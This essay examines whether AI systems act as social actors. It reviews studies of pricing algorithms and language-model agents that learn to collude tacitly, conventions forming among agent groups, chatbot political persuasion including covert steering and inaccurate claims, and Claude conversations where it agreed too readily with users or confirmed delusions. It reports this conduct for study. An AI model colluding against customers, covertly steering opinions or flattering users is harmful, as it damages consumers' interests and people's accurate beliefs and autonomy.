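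A system can also serve a different purpose from the one people set for it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recount the case of a widely used program that helped hospitals decide which patients needed more care. The program used past spending to measure need. Less had been spent on Black patients because of inequalities in the health system, so the program underestimated how ill they were, and hospitals trusted its scores as objective.

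Rehak could cite this case, because its cause was a design decision, as he says it always is. The designers chose to measure need by spending and could choose a better measure. But nobody had decided that Black patients should receive less care. These facts are the same whether the result is called a defect in a tool or the decision of an actor. The argument that purposes come from outside the system does not help to determine how often such a mismatch goes unnoticed, which is a factual question.

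### Normal technology

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects, many of which nobody can predict. By "normal", the word they also use in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they mean that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. They can hold this view without claiming that AI lacks intentions.

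They divide the path from the laboratory to society into four stages. Engineers develop a model, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to accommodate them. Each stage takes time, and the last can take decades. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the cost of not replacing it. AI does good or harm only when somebody deploys it, so people have many opportunities to decide how it is used. The limits on what a system can do also lie mostly outside it, and it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, a more capable agent still cannot publish on the café's website unless the owner gives it the password.

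The evidence on how people use agents partly supports this. Anthropic concluded that its users give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. Unreliability is also a good reason for caution. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that Kapoor and Narayanan want developers to measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. A bank might reasonably reject an agent that is right 95 per cent of the time if nobody can tell when it will be wrong.

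*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that comparing superintelligent AI to ordinary technology hides how large the changes it would bring are, and that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. The first point is a prediction that only the behaviour of future systems can settle. The second may explain why people believe the essay, but it is not evidence that the essay is wrong.

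A more immediate problem is that not everyone gets these opportunities to decide. The bank chooses whether to deploy the filter and how to set it, while the customer discovers the result in the restaurant. This does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who are arguing about whether people can steer the technology and how quickly it will spread. A filter could take ten years to spread through the banks, as they would expect, and still be an actor for each person it blocks.

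*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* objects to the essay's name, arguing that the essay allows for systems that think almost as generally as people do and that it is strange to call such systems normal. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this, since they write that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title if it had got their point across.

They add that their thesis is "as much a prescription as a prediction". They think the limits on AI lie outside the systems and that people should keep them there. If banks and hospitals began to give agents money, passwords and permission to act without approval, the thesis would become less accurate as a description but no worse as advice.

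### Libraries, markets and bureaucracies

In *Science* in 2025, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argued that large AI models are cultural and social technologies, which let people use what other people have learned. Writing, printing and libraries also do this, as do markets, which condense what many buyers and sellers know into prices, and bureaucracies, which condense people's circumstances into categories and files. Someone who asks a language model for a letter of complaint gets a text based on many letters and other documents that people wrote. On this view, it is more useful to ask who gains and who loses when knowledge circulates in a new way, as historians ask about the printing press, and it is a mistake to ask whether the model is an intelligent agent.

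Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues start from almost the same fact, which they call "distributed collective intelligence". They mean that a system combines information from more people than any individual could consult, much as an electorate or a company combines what its members know. They count this among the qualities that make AI an actor. But they exclude markets from the list of actors, while Farrell and his colleagues offer markets as a good comparison for AI. So people can agree about how models get their knowledge and still disagree about whether models are actors.

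Whether a model is a tool or an actor in society depends on how people connect it to everything else. A chatbot that only answers questions is like a library, because the reader decides what to do with the answer. A system that approves or rejects benefit claims is more like an office in a bureaucracy. Farrell and his colleagues compare AI to bureaucracies, among other things, and people certainly treat a tax office as an actor. Their account therefore challenges the claim that AI is an agent more than the claim that some AI systems are actors.

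Their account also describes a model that has learned to continue human text very well, but it is less complete for a system that has also learned by trying things and being rewarded for results, as AlphaGo did when it played against itself. A coding agent that reads an error message and changes its approach is also using information that was not in any library. This part of the disagreement is about facts, because researchers could investigate how much of an agent's success comes from human text and how much from trial and error.

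### Agency as something people attribute

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, reject the assumption, shared by Harari and many of his critics, that a machine either has agency or lacks it. They argue that agency is a relation that people attribute to someone or something in a particular situation, partly to hold that person or thing to account.

Timaite and Castelle draw some of their evidence from languages. In English, "the boy" has the same grammatical form in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell". In some other languages, such as Samoan, speakers can mark the boy who threw the rock differently from the boy who fell. Anthropologists can use such markers to study whom people regard as acting, and in which situations. Timaite and Castelle also cite an experiment in which some people who talked to a chatbot later described it as an agent and others did not.

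The anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman divide agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means that others may praise or blame the behaviour, and that the one who acts has rights and duties. Timaite and Castelle used this distinction to examine six definitions of an agent that researchers in AI and related fields published in the 1990s. All six included control and design. Only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any duty to others, and none mentioned praise, blame or rights.

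Who is held accountable can change even when a person's movements hardly do. If a man driving an ordinary car hits a cyclist, people will hold him accountable, but if he is sitting behind the wheel of a self-driving car, they may hold the manufacturer accountable instead. Examining the man or the car's software would not show who is accountable, because that depends on law and custom.

Timaite and Castelle conclude that it makes no sense to say that AI models have "increasing agency". That goes too far if it means that the models haven't changed. A coding agent, unlike a fraud filter, can work around obstacles. Timaite and Castelle could call this a difference in flexibility and still deny that flexibility alone is agency. Dung and others use "agency" to mean something very close to flexibility, so that dispute is about words. But Timaite and Castelle are right that no test of a model can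 show who must answer for what it does.

If people began to hold AI systems to account, the systems would become agents in the sense that Timaite and Castelle prefer, so their view does not make AI a tool either. They suggest that society could decide deliberately whether systems become agents, by having regulators license those that companies present as agents.

### Who disappears from the sentence

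A bank that tells an applicant "our system declined your application" instead of "we declined your application" draws attention away from its own role in the decision. Timaite and Castelle argue that companies have an incentive to convince the public that their models are agents, because people may then blame an opaque neural network for a harm instead of those who built and sold it. Rehak likewise argues that talk of independent agents diverts attention from the companies and authorities that buy such systems and use them for their own ends.

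Critics had already made this complaint about actor-network theory. The sociologist Monica Casper warned in 1994 that attributing agency to things could deflect attention from the people who hold power. *What has become of critique* likewise argues that the theory's vocabulary is poorly suited to studying a world of growing inequality and concentrated power. If a researcher lists the employer, the software and the office door together as actors, a reader may not notice that the employer owns the software and the door.

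Timaite and Castelle show that companies would have a reason to shift blame in this way, but not that they do it or that it works. Researchers could test part of the claim by describing the same harm to two groups, calling the system an agent for one and a tool for the other, and comparing whom each group blames. The result might depend on the case.

Calling a system a "tool" can also obscure who is responsible for a decision. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can say that it only supplies a tool and that the employer makes the decisions. The employer can say that it followed the ranking. The rejected applicant then has nobody to complain to, even though neither company has called the software an agent.

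Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues can also reply that their model does not release a system's owners from responsibility. They describe the authority of an AI system as "entirely derivative", because it comes from the people and institutions that rely on it. A system that makes a serious mistake cannot restore trust by apologising and promising to reform, so people have to do that. Amazon once built a program to assess job applications. It learned from past hiring in a male-dominated industry and marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Apparently nobody at Amazon wanted this, so it is useful to consider what the program did separately from what the company intended. But Amazon had chosen the data, and it later scrapped the program.

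Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues acknowledge that calling AI an actor does not settle who is accountable for harm. Their diagram may make the problem slightly worse, because it puts AI and enterprises in separate corners even though enterprises own most of the systems in the AI corner. Attaching each system to its owner would keep what is useful in the model and meet much of the critics' complaint. The customer in the restaurant, for example, needs to know both that a filter blocked her card, so that she can ask what triggered it, and that the filter belongs to her bank, where somebody can unblock the card.

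## How groups of AI systems form prices, conventions and norms

A customer can call her bank about its fraud filter, but it is harder to know whom to call when a result comes from several systems responding to one another. Suppose two petrol stations on the same road let software set their prices, and each owner wants only to earn more. If both programs learn that undercutting is unprofitable, drivers will pay more than they would under competition, even though the owners never spoke and neither told the software to keep prices high. Economists call this tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without an agreement because each expects the others to retaliate against a price cut.

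### How programs learn not to undercut

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) used simulations to show how pricing algorithms can keep prices high. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. If each firm considers only today's profit, both end up charging about 1.47, the competitive price. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92, the monopoly price. When both firms charge 1.92, either could earn more today by slightly undercutting the other and taking some of its customers, so high prices last only if a firm that cuts its price loses more later than it gains now.

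Each firm used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The program chooses among 15 prices and remembers what both firms charged in the previous period, which gives 225 possible situations. It keeps a table that estimates how much each price is worth in each situation, 3,375 estimates in all, and after every period it revises one of them:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

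Here α is how quickly the program learns, and δ (0.95 in the main simulations) is how much it values the next period's profit compared with this one's. The program picks prices at random at first, but over time it increasingly picks the price with the highest estimate.

The last term of the formula makes collusion possible. Suppose one program cuts its price and makes a large profit, and the other then lowers its price too. The first program is now in a situation where no price earns much, so it lowers its estimate of the value of the cut. Nobody programmed either of them to retaliate, and they have no way to communicate except through their prices.

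In these simulations, profits rose 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, depending on how fast the programs learned and how long they experimented. With the settings that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, profits rose 85 per cent of the way with two firms, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

High prices could also mean that the programs had failed to learn, so the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its price by about 13 per cent in the next period. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the program that made the first cut ended up worse off. Programs without memory, which could not retaliate against a cut, and programs that gave no weight to future profits both earned little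 more than competitive profits. These results are strong evidence that retaliation kept the simulated prices high.

However, the programs learned slowly. With mid-range settings they took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, so a shop that changed its prices every hour would need 97 years. Calvano and colleagues note that prices began to rise much earlier, and a firm could first train its program on old sales records.

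### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in Germany in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used public data on German petrol prices to study how the software affected competition. Stations do not announce that they use it, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how many times a day a station changed its price, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how strongly its price followed crude oil and the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met this standard.

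Adopters might have raised their prices for some other reason, so the researchers considered how many of a brand's stations had adopted the software. A brand's headquarters may help its stations pay for it, which would make adoption more likely at a station regardless of local conditions. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), report in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent.

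Stations without a local competitor gained nothing from adopting the software. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it, and they were then almost 40 per cent higher than in areas where none had. Better demand prediction should also have helped stations without competitors, so weaker competition is the more likely explanation. Where all stations had adopted the software, they also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This resembles the retaliation in the simulations.

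The researchers could not see which software each station used. The programs may have learned separately that undercutting is unprofitable, or neighbouring stations may have bought the same program. Harrington (2024) reports that many German stations adopted software from one developer, a2i Systems. A shared program could coordinate prices using data from every station that uses it. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that any of the companies behaved anticompetitively.

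Tenants in the United States have raised the same issue about RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) quotes a RealPage executive on the software's part in a 14.5 per cent rise in Nashville rents: "I think it's driving it, quite honestly." RealPage has a reason to overstate its software's effect, so the remark is weaker evidence than the German margins.

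### Language models as sellers

Language models do not need hundreds of thousands of periods. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) put two GPT-4 agents into a market like Calvano's for 300 periods. Each agent saw the last 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The instructions told it to maximise long-run profit, but did not mention retaliation or price wars, or that the competitor was a computer.

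The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, each with an added sentence that a shopkeeper could write without expecting it to matter. The first version added that the agent should not do anything that undermines profitability, and the second added that charging less than a competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices rose above the competitive level with both, but the first version led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's.

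The agents' notes sometimes warned against starting a price war. A model's explanation may have little to do with what it does, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the notes affected prices. They went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced the notes with a single sentence. Advice against a price war raised the next price by about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup, and advice to undercut lowered it by about as much, so the notes had a modest effect on prices.

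In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79. By Calvano's measure, profits rose 43 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The Q-learning programs raised profits further but took far longer to do so.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market where collusion is harder because the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most older kinds of learning program ended up near the competitive price, so learning does not lead to collusion in every market. The language models' prices depended on how the researchers set up the models. Agents that saw every past price, including the competitor's, and set a new price each period kept prices high. Agents that received a summary of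 past results and revised their plans only every 25 periods drove prices down almost to cost.

In further tests in a less competitive market, hiding the competitor's prices and summarising the history lowered prices more than any other single change. A manager might choose the summary only because it is cheaper to consult a model every 25 periods than every period, and so unknowingly decide whether customers benefit from competition.

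Firms with no hope of collusion may still adopt such agents. The agents that worked from summaries competed with four of the older programs for 2,000 periods and took 71 to 72 per cent of the combined profit, mostly by undercutting them. Once the competitor also switches to a language model, prices depend on the information available to both agents.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether collusion persists when the sellers differ. They used DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, and called an agent patient if they instructed it to consider long-term profits.

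| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two patient agents, one running a larger model | 21% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less access to past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
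| Five patient agents | 3% |

Three sellers took longer than two to coordinate but reached higher prices, and collusion weakened only when there were four sellers. When the models differed in size, the smaller one tended to follow the larger one, so the difference in ability did not protect customers.

Real markets often have more than five sellers, and the sellers use different software, which should make collusion less likely than in most of the simulations. But real sellers can do things the simulated ones could not. Fish and colleagues mention an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models could communicate by other means and used them to collude.

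### Agreeing on a letter

A convention is an arbitrary pattern of behaviour that a group shares, such as shaking hands. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether language models would form one without anybody proposing it. *Science Advances* published the experiment in 2025.

The basic game has 24 agents, all running the same model. The software picks two of them at random, and each chooses one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent remembers only its last five games and has no information that it belongs to a group. There is no reward for agreement across the group.

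Early games mostly failed because the agents kept meeting partners with different histories. Then one letter became more common than the others, and all the agents adopted it. Three of the four models reached agreement by round 15, and the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, as did groups that could choose any of the 26 letters.

Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, even when single agents showed no preference. In one test with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents without any memory chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in 10,000 trials, which is consistent with chance. By their third game they chose M 56.3 per cent of the time, and groups tended to settle on M.

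The preference came from how the agents responded to their past interactions. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 84.8 per cent of the time, but an agent with the opposite history chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. Safety testing one model with one question at a time would miss this kind of bias. Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers should also test groups of models.

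They then tried to overturn a convention by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share needed depended on the model and on which letter the group had started with. In one case, a single agent in a group of 48 (2 per cent) was enough, while another case took 67 per cent. Llama 3.1 groups that started on the weaker letter abandoned it without any such agents. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent.

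Matching letters is much simpler than most social life. The agents met at random, all ran the same model, and had no reason to prefer one outcome to another. A norm usually also involves disapproval of those who break it, and the game gave agents no way to disapprove. The four models are also old, so the specific thresholds matter less than how widely they varied.

### Moltbook

Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a Reddit-like forum where AI agents post, comment and vote while people mostly watch. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents there for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards. Communities developed their own norms, and agents enforced them even across community boundaries. But the agents often did not behave as their profiles described, and they had little real dialogue. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) similarly reports that the network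 was as well connected as a human one but may have been only a shallow imitation of one, without sustained exchange.

Early Moltbook posts about "Crustafarianism", a mock faith concerned with memory and identity, do not prove Harari's expectation that machines will invent religions. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) cautions that public posts cannot show how much of this activity came from people prompting their agents. The site also did little or nothing to check whether an agent or a person was operating an account. Reliably estimating how much of the activity people directed would require records from the agents' owners, such as the instructions they gave.

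According to *Form Without Function* (2026), every agent on the site also follows the same platform files, one of which contains rules. If thousands of agents behave alike, they may have learned from one another or may only have read the same file. But a shared file cannot by itself explain why norms differed between communities. Something else must have contributed, such as the agents' exchanges, the topics or the owners. Researchers could learn more by checking whether behaviour changes when the files do.

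The evidence about norms is weaker than the evidence about prices. For prices, controlled simulations and data from petrol stations agree. The letter game shows that groups of models can form a convention by themselves, but Moltbook does not show that they have done so in public, because people and shared instructions could also explain the behaviour there.

### The group, its members or their owners

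In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) argues that criminologists should study AI agents as members of society that interact with one another, not only as tools. If two agents distorted prices without breaking any law, he would call their behaviour deviant. This approach treats individual agents as actors, which fits the petrol stations well because a driver has to respond to the price a station's program sets, and a regulator can examine that program.

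It is harder to call the group an actor. List and Pettit consider a company an agent because it has procedures for forming common aims, which two pricing programs lack. Each program serves its own firm and would undercut the other if that were more profitable. The agents in the letter game had no information that they were part of a group. High prices and a shared letter result from many separate choices, as a market price does. A team of agents with a common task and a way of settling disagreements could count as an actor.

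The owners choose the software, its instructions and the data it receives, so they are responsible for much of what follows, even if they did not choose the high price. But an owner may not be able to undo the high price alone, because each controls only one station's program. If one owner orders a price cut, the other station's program may match it at once, and the first owner will earn less without gaining any customers.

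Clark and Ershov point out that in most countries a firm can legally adopt pricing software on its own initiative, even if tacit collusion results. They suggest that authorities could test programs in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag any that keep prices high by punishing price cuts. Where competitors all buy their software from one supplier, that supplier could also change every program at once.

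## How AI systems change what people believe and how they think

In the letter game, only other programs picked up the habit of choosing M, but AI systems also influence people. A chatbot's arguments can change someone's opinion. People can also absorb its words and ideas without any argument, much as they absorb an accent, or ask it what to think or do and follow the answer. Print and television influenced people in similar ways, and people don't generally consider them agents, so these effects do not by themselves show that AI systems are agents.

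### Persuasion in conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025), published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion so far, with more than 91,000 conversations between language models and adults in the UK. Researchers told 19 models to argue for positions on 707 political issues. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. Participants moved an average of 9.4 points further towards the model's position than people who had no such conversation.

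A written argument from an AI system can have much of the persuasive effect of a conversation with one. In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, reading 200 words by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people's opinions by 6.1 points. A conversation with the same model moved them about 3 points more, and 36 to 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which is often what people fear most, added less than half a point. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points.

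Training aimed at persuasion could have a larger effect. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would change the person's mind most, and the software sent that reply. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, so a group without much money could build an effective persuasive model.

The most persuasive settings also produced more false claims. Across all the conversations, an automated check rated 81 per cent of claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. For one version of GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 78 to 62 per cent when the researchers told it to rely on facts, perhaps because a model told to produce many facts runs out of true ones. The researchers estimated that combining all the best settings would move people by 15.9 points, or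 26.5 if they had disagreed at the start, but that about 30 per cent of the claims would be inaccurate. The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion, since a model told to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

Opinions about presidential candidates moved less. Lin and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2025, had 2,306 Americans chat with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. According to Science in Poland, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris and likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump, about four times the effect of traditional advertising. In Canada and Poland, the shifts averaged about ten points, Smithsonian Magazine reports. About a third of the American effect lasted a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). The researchers had told the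 models to stick to facts, but in all three countries the models made more inaccurate claims for right-wing candidates. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

### Debaters, canvassers and machines

People also persuade one another, so it matters whether AI does it better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders, including four world champion debaters. The debaters picked the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 6,923 participants did not know whether they were typing to a person or a machine.

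| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | About 9.7 |
| AI without limits | About 13 to 14 |

The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. This suggests that the AI's advantage came more from how much it said than from any special insight into people. The result might be different face to face, or if the human persuader were a friend.

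AI also persuaded people to give more to charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while talking with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers asked people about the same political issues five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. Participants were poor at spotting falsehoods, which is itself a harm. Whether they felt a persuader had lied barely depended on how many of its claims were inaccurate.

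### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

All these experiments paid people to have conversations meant to change their minds. In ordinary chatbot use, the topic being argued might never come up. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, the researchers told the chatbot to argue quietly against some users' views on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when a conversation offered a natural opening.

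Chances to bring up the policy were rare. After five weeks, only a third of these users had seen it mentioned, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. By the end of the eight weeks the share had risen only to 60 per cent, even though the researchers were paying people to have at least ten conversations a week.

Hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A single open attempt to persuade a different group at the end of the study moved opinions by 0.49 points. When opinions were converted to votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the smaller shift could have been due to chance.

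The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the open conversation, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately, before it could fade. Judging by the earlier experiments, though, it would still be several times larger than the hidden effect after a month. Lack of exposure does not explain the whole difference either, because even if the entire hidden effect came from the 60 per cent who saw a mention, it was only about 0.08 points for each of them. A passing remark seems to persuade much less than a long argument.

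The study is the best evidence so far about ordinary use, though it covers only one policy. A one-point shift could still decide a close election if a company applied it to millions of users without anyone noticing. Stronger attempts to sway users are easier to catch. In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or sinus treatments. Users noticed at once, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions.

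Subtler steering is harder to identify. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults talk for a month to a companion chatbot called Day without telling them its aims in each conversation. Some felt pushed when Day kept returning to a subject, and one said it had "a mind of its own", but participants learned its aims only when the researchers revealed them. Suspicion offers some protection. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive when correcting people's misconceptions about economics if they saw it as politically biased.

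### Whose purpose it was

In all the persuasion experiments, people chose the position and told the model to argue for it. The results show that models can persuade people, but they are not evidence that any model had a political aim of its own.

The software that picked the most persuasive of a dozen replies comes closest to an agent, because it chose each reply by its predicted effect on the reader, which it had learned to predict from records of earlier conversations. Like the recommender system that learned from past users, it was pursuing a goal by Kenton and colleagues' causal test, at least if its training is counted as part of the system. But the researchers had supplied that goal too.

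Television changed how people voted without being an agent. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared American towns where cable companies had introduced Fox News by 2000 with towns where they had not. In 2007 they estimated that the channel had raised the Republican share of the vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. Hidden persuasion by chatbots has about as small an effect, and in both cases somebody has to decide on the slant.

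Unlike television, a chatbot can answer a user's particular objections, and it does so in private. Anyone who suspected Fox News of bias could record a broadcast and show it to others. To find a slant in a chatbot, a journalist would need to compare many users' conversations or ask the chatbot the same questions many times.

### Words that spread from ChatGPT

ChatGPT was well known for often using the word "delve". The word became much more common in scientific papers after the chatbot's release in November 2022, but many scientists may only have pasted in text that ChatGPT had written. Unscripted speech is better evidence of whether people's own vocabulary has changed, because speakers can't paste in text.

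Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, searched podcasts for words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", and later extended the study to cover episodes up to April 2026. They kept 824,634 episodes that sounded spontaneous. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they combined usage data for other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids and whose use had followed the same path as "delve" before ChatGPT's release.

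Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in about 44 per cent more science and technology podcast episodes than this comparison predicted. The rise was smaller in education and business podcasts and absent in sports. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, though the evidence was clear for only 13 of them. The effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis with false, earlier release dates, so these words were probably not already becoming more common.

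Use of "delve" then declined, and by 2026 people were using it less than the comparison predicted, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common than predicted. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid "delve" after newspapers and social media made it a sign of AI writing. Newer OpenAI models also use it less.

In a separate experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that the researchers had told to prefer certain words, such as "mug" over "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 of them had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary.

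The experiment shows that people can pick up a chatbot's words without realising it, but it lasted only one session, so it does not show that the habit persists. The podcasts cover years but cannot show how any particular speaker learned a word. Some may have learned "delve" from colleagues who used ChatGPT, or from reading text it had written.

None of this requires the chatbot to have a goal. People copy one another's words to about the same extent when they talk, without anyone trying to teach them. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted the public to say "delve", and the chatbot's preference for the word came out of its training.

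Printers had to make such choices deliberately. William Caxton, who brought printing to England, complained in 1490 that he did not know whether to write "egges" or "eyren", because the word for eggs varied across the country. His choices and those of later printers helped to standardise written English. A press reproduces the same page each time, whereas a chatbot writes something new for each user but with the same tendencies, so its readers are less likely to notice that their texts come from the same source. Having one source for so many people makes a chatbot similar to early broadcasting, when a few stations reached almost everyone.

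### When everyone asks the same adviser

People can pick up ideas from AI systems as well as words, and the ideas matter more. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, published in *Science Advances*, about 300 people wrote very short stories. Some could ask GPT-4 for ideas first. Readers rated the stories by writers who had this help as more creative, especially when the writers were not very creative to begin with. But those stories were also more similar to one another than the stories people wrote alone.

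Each writer benefited from the help, so none had a reason to refuse it, and none could see the drawback without reading everyone else's stories. This is a small example of Winner's technological drift.

If every writer used the same printed book of plots, it would probably have a similar effect. The experiment also used only one model and one kind of writing. If writers consulted several models with different tendencies, or asked for help only after they had their own idea, their stories might stay more varied.

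### Handing over judgement

Some people ask a chatbot whether their partner is abusive, or what to write to an estranged sister, and act on the answer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined how often such conversations could leave people worse off. They had Anthropic's Claude classify 1.5 million of its conversations with the public from one week of December 2025. Several of them, including Sharma, worked at Anthropic.

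They consider a person disempowered to the extent that any of these is true:

- The person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate.
- Their value judgements are not authentically their own.
- Their actions do not fit their values.

Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might press her to rank jobs above nature, against her own values. Or it might write her a letter to the council that does not express her views. The definition does not count every request for help as a loss of control. Following a doctor's advice is often sensible, and someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has a satnav still controls her life.

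People's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. The most common severe form was the potential to distort beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion, which appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of people handing over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI were rarer. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1 per cent of those about software.

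Actual harm was harder to find. Users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and to have acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. In some of the latter, people sent a message Claude had written and then regretted it, typically with comments such as "it wasn't me". These figures are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets a message may never go back to tell the chatbot.

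The rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, 0.076 per cent would be 76,000 a day. The rates are also approximate. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so an error of one level could turn a moderate case into a severe one.

Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025. The rate also rose within personal topics, so a shift towards those topics does not fully explain the increase. Newer models, changes in who leaves ratings, or changes in how much users are willing to confide may have contributed.

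### Why people like being told they are right

Users usually started these exchanges by asking "am I wrong?" or "what should I say?", and Claude answered with a verdict or a script. When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it did so mostly by agreeing too readily with what they already suspected, and only rarely by inventing facts.

Users tended to rate conversations with the potential to disempower them more favourably than average, including those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Their ratings were lower only when they had acted and regretted it. People who regret sending a message have therefore noticed the problem, unlike most people who have come to believe in a conspiracy against them.

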